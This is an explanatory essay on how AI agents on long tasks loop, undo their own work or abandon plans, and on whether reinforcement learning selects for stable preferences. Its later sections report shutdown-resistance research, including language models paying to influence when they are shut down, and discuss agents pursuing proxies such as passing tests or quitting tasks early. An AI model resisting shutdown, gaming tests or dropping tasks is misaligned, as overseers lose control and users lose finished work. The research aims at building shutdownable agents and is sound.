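# Looping, undone work and abandoned plans as costs of unstable preferences in AI agents

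## How an agent can undo its own work

An AI agent has unstable preferences if its ranking of the possible results of its work changes during a task, even though it has learned nothing that bears on the ranking. This hardly matters on a task of five steps, but on a task of several hundred, the agent can undo work it did an hour before, switch back and forth between two designs, or abandon a part of the job it could have finished. Doing so uses up steps that the rest of the task may need. This can happen without anyone exploiting the agent. The subject draws on decision theory, where philosophers and economists have long argued about what harm inconsistent preferences do, and on the engineering of language-model agents, whose builders keep finding repeated and abandoned work in their logs.

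### The agent, its harness and its score

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make an agent of it, developers give it tools, which are functions it can request by name: run this command, open that file, search for these words. A surrounding program, the harness, reads each request, runs the tool, adds the result to the agent's history and calls the model again, until the model hands in its work or the harness stops it. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, write one round of this process as follows:

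$$u_t \sim \pi(c_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = \mathcal{T}(s_t, u_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(c_t, u_t, o_{t+1})$$

At step $t$ the model draws a decision $u_t$ from its policy $\pi$, the rule for choosing the next action. The decision changes the environment from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and returns an observation $o_{t+1}$. The context $c_t$, the text the model receives as input, then grows to include both. The policy's only input is this context, so if the record of what the agent has done is wrong or incomplete, the agent has a poor basis for its next choice. The notation has no separate term for preferences. If an agent of this kind has them, they are somewhere within $\pi$, and an observer has to infer them from its choices.

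An agent on a long task can accumulate more text than its model can read at once. Zhuang and colleagues ran seven models on 82 engineering assignments, and the average run took between 50 and 337 recorded events, counting both model outputs and tool calls. Many harnesses therefore use context compression, which replaces the older history with a summary. In the experiments in *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that repeat themselves, the model summarizes its older history whenever the full history exceeds 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Other harnesses divide the work between agents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one in which the first agent breaks a product specification into a task list and a second implements the items one at a time, leaving files for the next session. Either way, an agent at step 300 knows what happened at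 step 20 mostly from notes, and if those notes record a decision without the reason for it, the agent may reconsider it.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final result that gets a score. Its trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and observations. Anthropic illustrates the difference between trajectory and outcome with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. An outcome reward is a score given once, for that final result. The benchmark of Zhuang and colleagues similarly counts a run as successful if the final state of the environment meets every item on a hidden checklist, so an agent that twice undoes its own work before reaching that state succeeds as fully as one that reaches it directly.

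In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and a grader scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that the actions it took in well-scored attempts become more likely in similar contexts, and the actions it took in badly scored attempts less likely. In a simple version, the size of the adjustment is the attempt's reward minus the average reward over all attempts. An outcome reward gives the whole attempt a single score, so every action in it gets the same adjustment, and a pointless detour in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The detour becomes less likely only over many attempts, and only if those that contain it score worse on average than those that do not. Chen and colleagues give the single reward per attempt as one reason why they did not use this kind of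 training on task success.

### Cycles and reversals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, and holds that, by definition, nobody prefers X to Y and Y to X at the same time. Transitivity also requires that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z prefer X to Z. Preferences that violate transitivity can form a cycle, with X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. An agent with such a cycle has no best option among the three, and nobody can assign the options numbers, or utilities, so that the preferred one of each pair always has the higher number.

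The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person drives from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back to Palo Alto, using up time and energy to end where the trip began. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) retells the story with San Jose in place of Palo Alto and taxi rides as the waste. In both versions, the traveler wastes resources without being swindled. In a 2008 talk that uses Memphis, New York and Chicago as the cities, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, mentions two separate dangers: an agent can slip into such a circle and exhaust its resources unaided, and other agents can find the circle and exploit it.

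Philosophers have mostly written about people who exploit an agent's unstable preferences. Their standard argument is the money pump, whose basic idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a new professor in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The professor would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more, but prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, the professor prefers the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges $20 a swap, so after three swaps the professor holds the original contract and is $60 poorer.

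The pump works only if the dean makes the right offers in the right order, though, and a victim who knows the offers in advance can sometimes escape. In the textbook form, only the last trade requires a payment. An agent that reasons backwards sees that it would accept that trade, so making the second trade would leave it with its original holding minus the payment. It prefers what it has after the first trade, so it stops there. Gustafsson responds with more elaborate pumps that also catch agents with foresight, but these still need someone to set up the sequence of offers. Omohundro's traveller needs only a road to go in circles, without anyone making offers. A coding agent is in much the same position, since it can make any edit to its files at any time, and each edit uses up steps.

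Gustafsson holds the traveller's and the professor's preferences constant throughout each decision problem, and the trouble lies in how those preferences fit together at a single time. In a preference reversal, by contrast, the agent chooses X over Y at one time and Y over X at another, with no relevant new information in between, though its preferences may be transitive at each moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a human example: a saver who always plans to put money aside for retirement but, each time the chance to save comes close, prefers to spend it on one more trivial indulgence. As the small reward draws near, its value rises faster than that of the large one and overtakes it, which reverses the saver's ranking.

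Stability and consistency are separate properties of an agent's preferences. An agent whose preferences never change can still go in circles forever if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If its preferences change during the day, an agent can undo in the afternoon what it did in the morning, even if those preferences were consistent at every moment.

An agent can also turn back halfway because it has no preference between two options. Preferences are incomplete if they leave some pair of options unranked, without treating the two as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Abraham sets out for the mountain to sacrifice Isaac, as God has commanded. If Abraham cannot weigh obeying God against saving his son, he can defensibly set out and just as defensibly turn back at the foot of the mountain. But turning back there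 is worse than never having left, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. An agent that ranks neither of two software designs above the other could likewise start building a program to one design and then turn back, even if its preferences were not cyclic and had not reversed.

### The same edits, four explanations

Suppose an agent has 200 steps to add an export feature to a program that handles its data through library A. It decides that library B would suit the program better and uses 40 steps to move the code over. The tests pass, but the agent then decides, without any new information, that A was the better choice and uses another 40 steps to move back. The program is now identical to the original, and the agent has used 80 steps without adding the export feature. Whether this lowers its reward depends on whether it can finish in the remaining 120 steps.

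The file history shows A, then B, then A again. An engineer could not conclude from that history alone that a preference had reversed.

Perhaps the agent went back because it found out, after the move, that library B cannot open the program's older data files. This is plan revision, because the agent changed its means but still had the same goal of a working program. One could fault its foresight for not checking first, but going back was the right response to the mistake.

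The agent may have meant the move as a trial and kept a copy of the old version in case B turned out to be slow. Search programs routinely backtrack like this, following a branch until it fails and then resuming from the fork. Zhuang and colleagues built a harness that lets agents do the same. It saves the agent's context and working files at every decision. An agent that judges its current path hopeless can return to an earlier checkpoint with a note of what it has learned, such as which hypotheses have proved false. With both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, agents that could rewind completed more tasks than agents that could only continue from where they were. This is fairly direct evidence that discarding one's own work can be good policy. The remedy is limited, though, because the harness restores files but cannot recall a network request that has already been sent.

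The fault may also have been in the harness. A program that crashes after the first migration and restarts from an outdated copy of the files will produce the same history without any choice by the model. Harness code can also keep an agent looping, and adjusting the model's preferences would not fix that code. Chen and colleagues mention a tool, IAL-Scan, which looks for code paths that can run without bound.

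These cases differ in what information reached the agent between the two moves and how the agent used it, so telling them apart requires the whole trajectory. Some cases are hard to classify even then. Suppose the agent left library A for a good reason, but the harness then compressed its history and the summary dropped the reason. The agent looks at the code afresh and moves back to A. It has reversed its choice without receiving any new information, yet what it wants from the program may not have changed.

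### Four patterns of waste

Loops are the easiest to find, because a program can search for them. Chen and colleagues count a step as a repeat if the agent makes a tool call that it has made before, with identical arguments, and receives the same observation. In symbols, if $a_t$ is the call at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation it returns and $\kappa$ a function that strips out differences of formatting, step $t$ is a repeat when

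$$(\kappa(a_t), o_t) = (\kappa(a_i), o_i) \quad \text{for some } i < t,$$

and a trajectory loops if it contains at least one repeat. Their example is an agent that has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server, gets a pair of coordinates, fails to mark that server as visited, and searches again, three times in all. The last two searches return what it already had.

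This strict definition counts it as a loop when a programmer edits a file, reruns the same test and gets the same error message, even though the rerun showed that the edit did not help. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, treats an agent as stuck only after it has taken the same action four times in a row and got the same result each time. That rule would not flag the programmer, but it also misses an agent that keeps cycling through three different calls.

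An agent can get stuck in a loop without any change in its preferences. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. He blames the bird's preferences, but they seem to have been stable, since it wanted the rival gone the whole time. The bird kept attacking because it wrongly believed the reflection was a rival.

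Self-undoing occurs when an agent reverses its own earlier change, for example by deleting code it wrote. The migration to library B and back is another example. A program can find candidates by checking whether a file has returned to an earlier version, but this check cannot distinguish a change of mind from a planned reversal. Accidental damage is different because the agent does not decide to give up its earlier work. In the benchmark of Zhuang and colleagues, all the requirements share one environment, so later work can accidentally break a requirement the agent had already met.

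If the agent in the example had moved to B a second time, its behavior might start to count as thrashing, which is switching between plans so often that little work on any of them gets finished. The word comes from operating systems, where it describes a computer that spends so much time moving data between memory and disk that it hardly runs any programs. Thrashing is a matter of degree, and a loop detector can miss it because the agent may never repeat a step. For example, an agent might write a third of a solution with library A, a third with library B and a third with neither.

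The hardest pattern to establish is premature abandonment, in which an agent drops a task or subgoal it could still have completed. Giving up on a hopeless subgoal is sensible, so calling abandonment premature depends on a claim about what would have happened if the agent had kept going. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports a fairly clear case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, a habit some people called "context anxiety", and the company's engineers responded by adding context resets to the harness. They treated the habit as a problem with the model's surroundings, which leaves open whether the model had in any sense lost its preference for finishing.

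An agent that wastes steps in these ways will often have less to show at the end of a long task, and reinforcement learning favours whatever earns more reward. Training on long tasks might therefore select for within-episode stability, meaning that an agent keeps the same ranking of outcomes throughout an episode. One view is that it does, because an agent that keeps changing its mind loses work, and that longer tasks create stronger pressure towards fixed preferences that a single consistent utility function can represent. A more sceptical view is that training removes only the wasted steps that reduce reward on the training tasks, and leaves preferences free to shift or stay incomplete wherever that doesn't reduce reward. Others argue from agents' behaviour that they become less coherent as tasks grow longer, whatever the reward ought to favour.

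## The view that long tasks select for stable preferences

The case for this view starts with the harm that inconsistent preferences do to the agent that has them. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky restates the traveler's circle using a diner with circular preferences among three pizza toppings. The diner pays a penny for one swap, accepts two more for free, and ends up with the original slice. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect and no worse in any other. Here, keeping the original slice would have been better because it would have saved the penny. A diner who ranked the three toppings from best to worst, in any of the six possible orders, would never pay to go around the circle. Under this argument, an agent can therefore prefer anything, as long as its preferences are consistent with one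 another.

Yudkowsky also gives an example in which the exchange rates change along the way. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and would have done better not to trade, however much she likes oranges. This is closer than the pizza circle to what happens when an agent changes its mind during a task, because Alice loses apples by giving 4 for each orange and later accepting fewer.

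An agent's main limited resource on a long task is steps. Suppose it uses 50 steps to get one test to pass early in a run, and later skips ten other tests that would have taken 5 steps each. If all the tests count equally, it could have passed nine more in the same number of steps. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If no single price per life fits the administrator's choices, the same money could have saved more people, apart from some complications about options too large to afford.

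### From wasted steps to selection

The waste caused by inconsistent preferences doesn't by itself make an agent change them. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists three ways coherence arguments could affect a real system. The agent might notice the waste and reform its own preferences. The process that produces the agent might favor consistent ones, either because people design them that way or because a selection procedure rewards success. Or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones. Reinforcement learning belongs to the second route because it selects for success. Grace works out only the first route in detail. She expects the other two to be similar but says she hasn't thought them through.

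The second route, through training, requires less of the agent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary written primarily by Grace, gives the conditions for self-reform: the agent has to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make it a priority, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to change its own preferences. In training, the algorithm changes the preferences, so the agent doesn't have to notice anything. Attempts with the waste only have to score lower than attempts without it.

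Grace gives two examples of why long tasks would select for stable preferences. In the first, two people who want to go to different places keep swapping the driver's seat, and they cover less distance in either direction than one driver would. In the second, a company cycles through three chief executives who disagree about everything, so one week it tries to expand into textiles and the next it tries to cut everything outside its central business. The company wastes a great deal of effort even if the executives don't sabotage each other. Grace argues more generally that an agent that sometimes pushes for A and sometimes against it moves the world less, with respect to A, than one that picks a side.

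The essay *Agency and Coherence* explains how selection can favor consistency even when nobody exploits the inconsistent, as with the drivers and the company. It describes a population of replicators, simple things that copy themselves, each with a random set of reflexes for turning one situation into another. Some replicators turn a first situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Others never return to a situation they have left, so they are more likely to arrive at any given situation. If arriving there helps them reproduce, their reflexes spread. Once there are enough consistent replicators, they begin to exploit the rest, which strengthens the pressure toward consistency. Developers usually train machine-learning models without rivals, so the essay predicts only the weaker pressure for them, though it adds up over enough training.

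Yudkowsky opens the essay by applying the idea to training. In his example, an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. He argues that to the extent that training removes this habit of trading at a loss, it makes the agent's decisions consistent with one another, even if no mechanism inside the agent checks them all.

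A reader of *Agency and Coherence* worked out when consistency is worth its price. One agent is always coherent and takes 1 unit of time per step. Another takes 0.99 units but acts incoherently on 1% of its steps. The reader concluded that the faster agent wins on average up to a depth of 68 steps. That figure fits a race in which a single incoherent step is enough to lose, because the chance of making none in $d$ steps is $0.99^d$, and

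$$0.99^{68} \approx 0.505, \qquad 0.99^{69} \approx 0.4998.$$

A longer task heavily favors the coherent agent only if a single incoherent step can ruin a lot of work. If an incoherent step wastes only its own time, the faster agent needs $d/0.99$ steps on average, at 0.99 units each. That comes to $d$ units, so the two agents tie on average, however long the task is. If each incoherent step also undoes the step before it, the faster agent falls about 1% behind.

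Yudkowsky adds that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very capable machine might go in circles of some kind. But if the circles are too complicated for people to recognize, the agent will look consistent to them. Outcome scores could still reflect the waste without anyone spotting the circle, but only if some attempts avoided it. If every attempt contained the same waste, none would score better for avoiding it, so training couldn't select against it.

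### Returning to the same target

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, reaches a similar view without starting from inconsistent trades. When he wrote, AI did badly at large, novel engineering projects and at writing long book series with a lot of foreshadowing, and it also didn't seem to want much. Soares argued that these were more or less the same fact. The world is large and full of surprises, so any plan for a distant result will have to change along the way. An agent can reliably reach that result only if it turns back toward it after each obstacle instead of pursuing something else.

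He calls this turning back "wanting" in the behaviorist sense. In this sense, an agent wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program already shows some wanting, because it steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

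Soares's argument is about an agent's ends, and it leaves the agent free to change its means. The agent that moved its code to library B and back may have been aiming at a working export feature the whole time. If so, the argument gives no reason to think that training would stop this kind of switching. The arguments about waste do, because switching and then switching back used up 80 steps.

Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target an agent keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on. Our ancestors' desires for good meals, warm nights and admiring friends led to reproductive success. An alien observer might have concluded that people wanted reproductive success itself, but people later invented birth control. Similarly, a coding agent could hold steadily to something that only accompanied good work during training, such as making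 tests pass. Selection for stable preferences would then give its developers an agent that reliably pursues the wrong thing.

Together, these arguments amount to a case in six steps:

1. On a long task, an agent has many chances to change its ranking of outcomes, and a change without new information tends to waste work.
2. Attempts that waste work score lower on average than attempts that do not.
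3. Reinforcement learning makes the behavior in higher-scoring attempts more common.
4. Training on long tasks therefore produces stable behavior: the agent keeps working toward the same result whatever gets in its way.
5. An agent that behaves this way across many tasks and obstacles does so because it keeps the same ranking of outcomes throughout each episode.
6. Training on long tasks therefore selects for stable preferences within an episode, and longer tasks select for them more strongly.

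The fifth step infers stable preferences from stable behavior, and the first four steps don't justify that inference. Soares doesn't draw it, since he makes no claim about an AI's internal states. Yudkowsky is also careful about it. Suppose the hospital administrator accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no options fall in between. These choices are consistent with a price of either $510,000 or $590,000 per life, and the administrator may never have thought of a price.

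### Utility functions over whole histories

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that consistency rules out much less than it seems to. Take any policy $\pi$, let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(h) = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent scores 1 at every step by doing what it does, so it maximizes $U$ perfectly. The same is true of a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action that starts with the letter A. It is also true of a coding agent that migrates to library B and back, because some utility function ranks that exact sequence of edits above every other. Grace gives the example of an airline, which can't claim to have tricked a passenger who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home, because the passenger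 may have wanted to visit Paris and come back.

Shah argues only against inferring goals from intelligence alone. He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but that is a fact about the people who build agents. He leaves room for arguments based on how people make agents, including arguments from training.

The first of Grace's two replies is that Shah's objection concerns what is logically possible, whereas a forecast needs probabilities. Pressure toward consistency can make some kinds of behavior much more common without making any kind impossible. Ronny Fernandez makes a related point in a reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez grants that every object in the universe perfectly maximizes some utility function of Shah's kind, but argues that if something is worth modeling as a utility maximizer, its behavior will seem goal-directed,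 at least to whoever is using the model.

Grace's second reply is that an inconsistent agent's behavior can look consistent. She imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership whose extra classes it can't attend. An observer could say the assistant wanted this exact series of purchases. But if it really wants a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, its own preferences give it a reason to change.

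This requires preferences that exist apart from behavior, and Grace defends that idea with the example of two parked cars. The couple in the first car are happy to sit there. The couple in the second disagree about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. Preferences can therefore affect what happens later even when an observer sees no difference now.

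Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied to Grace that she had not explained what the internal preferences of a real agent are. The closest she comes to a definition is a tendency to produce actions that favor some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances, which again describes behavior. Ngo compared utility to the health points of game characters, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are obviously related to health, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not learn how a liver works. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that theorems about health points would still be a great help in deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that they could help with that, but still objected to using them for design. His objection matters for the fifth step, which needs an account of what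 it means for an agent to keep a ranking of outcomes, beyond acting as if it had one.

Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. Grace distinguished weakly having goals, which means having some drive toward something at least some of the time, from strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that an agent of the first kind has a reason to become one of the second, but he doubted that an intelligent system must have goals even weakly. Neither claimed to know how strong the pressure toward that change is, and according to AI Impacts it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant." One reason for caution, which Grace notes, is that after hundreds of thousands of years people still violate expected utility theory in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. She doesn't put much weight on the comparison, since computers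 have quickly done other things that took people that long.

### What a task reward adds

The argument over what an agent wants matters less once a grader scores the work. An outcome reward depends only on the final state $s_T$ of a history $h$, so $R(h) = r(s_T)$. The agent that migrated to library B and back may have wanted the round trip for its own sake, and Shah's utility function would still describe it perfectly, but the grader doesn't use that function. If the 80 lost steps leave the export feature unfinished, the attempt scores lower than one that stayed with library A, and training makes such round trips less common.

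An outside standard also gives an agent a reason to keep its preferences stable over time, which consistency alone does not. Grace considers a creature that would give fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on any other day. She sees nothing incoherent in this, and so no obvious pressure on the creature to change. The pressure comes from whoever it works for. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. An agent that preferred library A in the first hour of every run and library B in the second would be in the same position. Its preferences could be coherent if they were about which library to use at which time, and they would be wasteful only because the hour makes no difference to the grader.

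This strengthens the first four steps but somewhat weakens the last two. The agent is now judged by the task's standard, which it can fail to meet without violating any standard of its own. AI Impacts observes that when an agent's creators are the ones who change it, it is less clear that they care about its coherence beyond wanting its preferences to match theirs. Training doesn't select against a reversal that leaves the score unchanged, whether or not a preference caused it.

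### Long tasks without lasting wants

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that Soares had overstated the connection between long tasks and wanting. A system can be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X, and it may do equally well if someone asks about Y instead. Christiano does expect more capable systems to want things more often, but he thinks this is because earning high reward in a wide variety of contexts favors wanting reward itself or something that reliably comes with it. He gives long tasks no special role. AI was already getting better at long tasks in 2023, and he thought each new model was evidence about this connection.

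Some later data fit both positions. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) hypothesizes that success on long tasks depends on simpler abilities such as persistence and adaptability, and introduces small tests for them. Scores on one adaptability test, modeled on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Soares would expect this if adapting to obstacles is most of what a long task requires, and Christiano would expect it if general competence raises both scores. In any case, the correlation doesn't measure whether an agent keeps the same ranking of outcomes, which is different from adapting well.

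In the discussion that followed, one participant defended Soares with an argument Soares had made earlier. Nobody can fully plan a series of biological experiments in advance, because the right next experiment depends on results that might come out in countless ways, and on how a scientist would rethink the subject in light of each. Even chess has too many possible games for a program to list its moves in advance. So something has to keep reasoning toward the goal as the results come in.

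Another participant answered that a developer could ask the system for a good action at every step. Human reviewers might rate each hour of its work by how well it seemed to serve a goal six months away. An AI trained on those ratings would have reason to care about the reviewers' approval of the current hour, and only the reviewers would need to care about the six-month goal. The participant acknowledged that it was unclear whether such a system could compete with one trained on the final result.

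A defender of Soares argued that a language model with a suitable prompt and harness does want things, even if people can see what it wants and control it. Christiano thought this changed the subject. If wanting X only means proposing ways around obstacles when the prompt asks for X, anyone can change what the system wants by changing the prompt. His concern was whether AI is dangerous, but the point also applies to stability. A harness that shows the model the same instruction at every step can keep it on one target for hundreds of steps, even if the model itself has no lasting preference for that target. Its behavior would satisfy the fourth step, but the fifth step's explanation of that behavior would be wrong.

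The participant who had proposed hourly ratings conceded that the reassurance about prompts and harnesses would no longer hold if an agent got most of its ability from extensive reinforcement learning, and less from imitating people and from human engineering. The six-step argument is about reinforcement learning on long tasks. One way to test for the effect of this training would be to replace the instruction halfway through a run. An agent that gets its stability from the prompt should switch to the new target at once, while an agent with a lasting preference for the old target should keep drifting back to it. But an agent with a lasting preference for following instructions would also switch, so switching wouldn't show that an agent lacks lasting preferences.

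## The view that training selects only against wasted steps

An agent can avoid undoing its own work by keeping one complete ranking of outcomes from start to finish, but other internal arrangements can also prevent it, and an outcome reward favors any arrangement that gets the same result. The agent could leave some options unranked and refuse to return to anything worse than what it gave up. It could change its mind but rarely act on the change, read its aim from a file at every step, or follow habits that happened to earn reward in training. On the sceptical view, training does not determine which of these arrangements the agent ends up with. This goes further than Shah's point that any behavior fits some utility function, because an engineer could look for these particular mechanisms.

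### Refusing to go back for less

Suppose an agent prefers A to A-minus, a slightly worse version of A, and doesn't rank B against either of them. If it starts with A, it may swap A for B and then B for A-minus. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they leave it with something worse than it started with. The philosopher Elliott Thornley discusses this case in a reply to John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which argues that agents gain by filling the gaps in their preferences.

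The trip to library B and back has this form if the agent can't rank the two libraries. Let A be the program on library A with 200 steps left. The first migration gives B, the program on library B with 160 steps left, and the second gives A-minus, the original program with 120 steps left. The agent prefers A to A-minus because the code is the same and A has more steps left. But if it can't rank the libraries, a difference of a few dozen steps may not give it a preference between B and either of the others.

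Thornley's remedy is a rule: an agent that has turned down an option never settles on anything it ranks below that option. Applied to the libraries, it works like this:

1. The agent has A and considers moving to B. It hasn't turned anything down yet, so it may move or stay.
2. It moves to B, and so turns down A.
3. It considers moving back, which would give it A-minus. It ranks A-minus below A, which it has turned down, so it refuses.
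4. It keeps B, which it doesn't rank below A.

If the agent stays with A at the first step, it loses nothing either. It never has to decide which library is better, and it might choose A on one occasion and B on another.

On a long task, the rule wouldn't stop the agent from moving to a third library and then a fourth, as long as it ranked none of them below one it had left. It would forbid another such move only if that left too few steps to finish and the agent noticed. The rule also requires a record of the options the agent has turned down. If the harness has compressed that record away, the agent at step 3 sees only B and A-minus and can't tell that it should refuse A-minus.

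Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the principle that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach, which rules out Thornley's remedy. Once the agent has B, it can no longer have A, and it has no preference between B and A-minus, so having once had A gives it no reason to refuse A-minus. This is a serious objection to Thornley's rule as a standard of rational choice, but training doesn't need the agent to have a good reason. If attempts that end in A-minus score worse than attempts that end in A or B, training favors whatever disposition keeps the agent away from A-minus.

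In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proved that an agent following a related rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain in a decision tree of any finite size, provided it knows the whole tree. Petersen calls the rule Dynamic Strong Maximality. Of the plans still open to it, the agent sets aside those it ranks below another, then picks any remaining plan that none of the others beat at an earlier point. Its preferences may have gaps, but they may not contain a cycle in which it strictly prefers each option to the next.

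The same holds when chance affects outcomes, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that reasons backward from the end of the tree doesn't need that condition. But Petersen shows that even with backward reasoning, an agent with incomplete preferences can miss a sure gain without the clause about earlier points, because it compares options only locally.

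Petersen's agents can leave options unranked, but some of the proofs assume that their preferences stay the same from one decision to the next. The results therefore count against only part of the view that long tasks select for stable preferences. They show that an agent can avoid waste without a single utility function, but not that it can do so while its ranking changes. The rule would not help an agent that came to prefer A-minus to A halfway through.

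### Training an agent to leave options unranked

Petersen's theorems don't show whether reinforcement learning can produce an agent with gaps in its preferences. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried to train such agents. They were interested in shutdown, which an agent might resist if it prefers long runs to short ones. They wanted agents that had no preference between runs of different lengths but still preferred good results to bad ones among runs of the same length. They counted an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chose X, and as lacking a preference if it chose between them at random.

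Each agent moved up, down, left or right on a small grid with three coins. A run ended after 4 steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added 4 more. At best, it could collect a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 3 in a long run. It could observe its position, which coins were left and whether the button was still there, but not how many runs it had already played.

The researchers grouped the runs into series of 64 and adjusted the reward for each coin according to the lengths of the earlier runs in the series. In run $i$, a coin of value $c$ earned

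$$\lambda^{\,N_i(l)-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $l$ is the length of the current run, $N_i(l)$ the number of earlier runs in the series with that length, $k$ the number of possible lengths, and $m$ the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. They set $\lambda$ to 0.9. Dividing by $m$ makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one, and the factor in front lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen often. After ten long runs in a row, the factor is $0.9^{5}\approx0.59$ for another long run and $0.9^{-5}\approx1.69$ for a short one.

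An agent that always chose the long run and played it perfectly would earn about 19 over the series, while one that chose the length by flipping a fair coin before every run would average about 67. The agent doesn't know which run it is in, so it can't alternate deliberately, and its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward does both.

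The researchers trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, giving each 131,072 runs. They measured how evenly each agent chose between the two lengths using entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. The ordinary agents averaged 0.199, which means choosing one length about 97% of the time. The agents with the adjusted reward averaged 0.9945, a split of about 54% to 46%. These agents collected 90% of what was available for the length they chose, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents, and learned to do so about as quickly.

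The random choice didn't cause any wavering within an episode. When the agent pressed the button, it went on to the coin worth 3, and when it didn't, it went to the coin worth 2. Choosing differently between episodes doesn't by itself waste steps within any of them.

The ordinary agents, however, are evidence for the other side. They moved at random at first, and the difference between 3 and 2 was enough for them to learn to press the button almost every time. A lack of preference survived only where the researchers rewarded it. One could also describe the agents with the adjusted reward as preferring a varied series of runs, in which case they don't lack a preference. The experiment can't distinguish between these descriptions because it defines preference by what the agent chooses.

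Thornley and colleagues also tested how large a difference in value the adjusted reward could offset. In a second grid, one coin was always worth 1, and they varied the other from 0.01 to 100 without dividing by $m$. The entropy stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth anything from 0.1 to 10, so the agents chose the less common length at least about 11% of the time even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other.

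Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such agents perform much worse. The 90% figure compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length, so choosing a short run doesn't lower its score. On the first grid, an agent that splits its runs evenly averages at most 2.5 coins, while one that always presses the button can get 3. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, since a longer run could offer any number of extra coins. Thornley and colleagues left total coins out of their measure because counting them would have required the agent to prefer long runs. But an ordinary grader counts them, so it would select against this particular gap.

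*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks, including language models. The paper's online summary describes a test unlike the training problems, in which four language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The share of answers in which they paid was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models fine-tuned on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain by paying. Reinforcement learning can thus weaken a preference in a language model as well as on a toy grid, but here too the researchers chose the reward for that purpose.

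### Sticking with a decision

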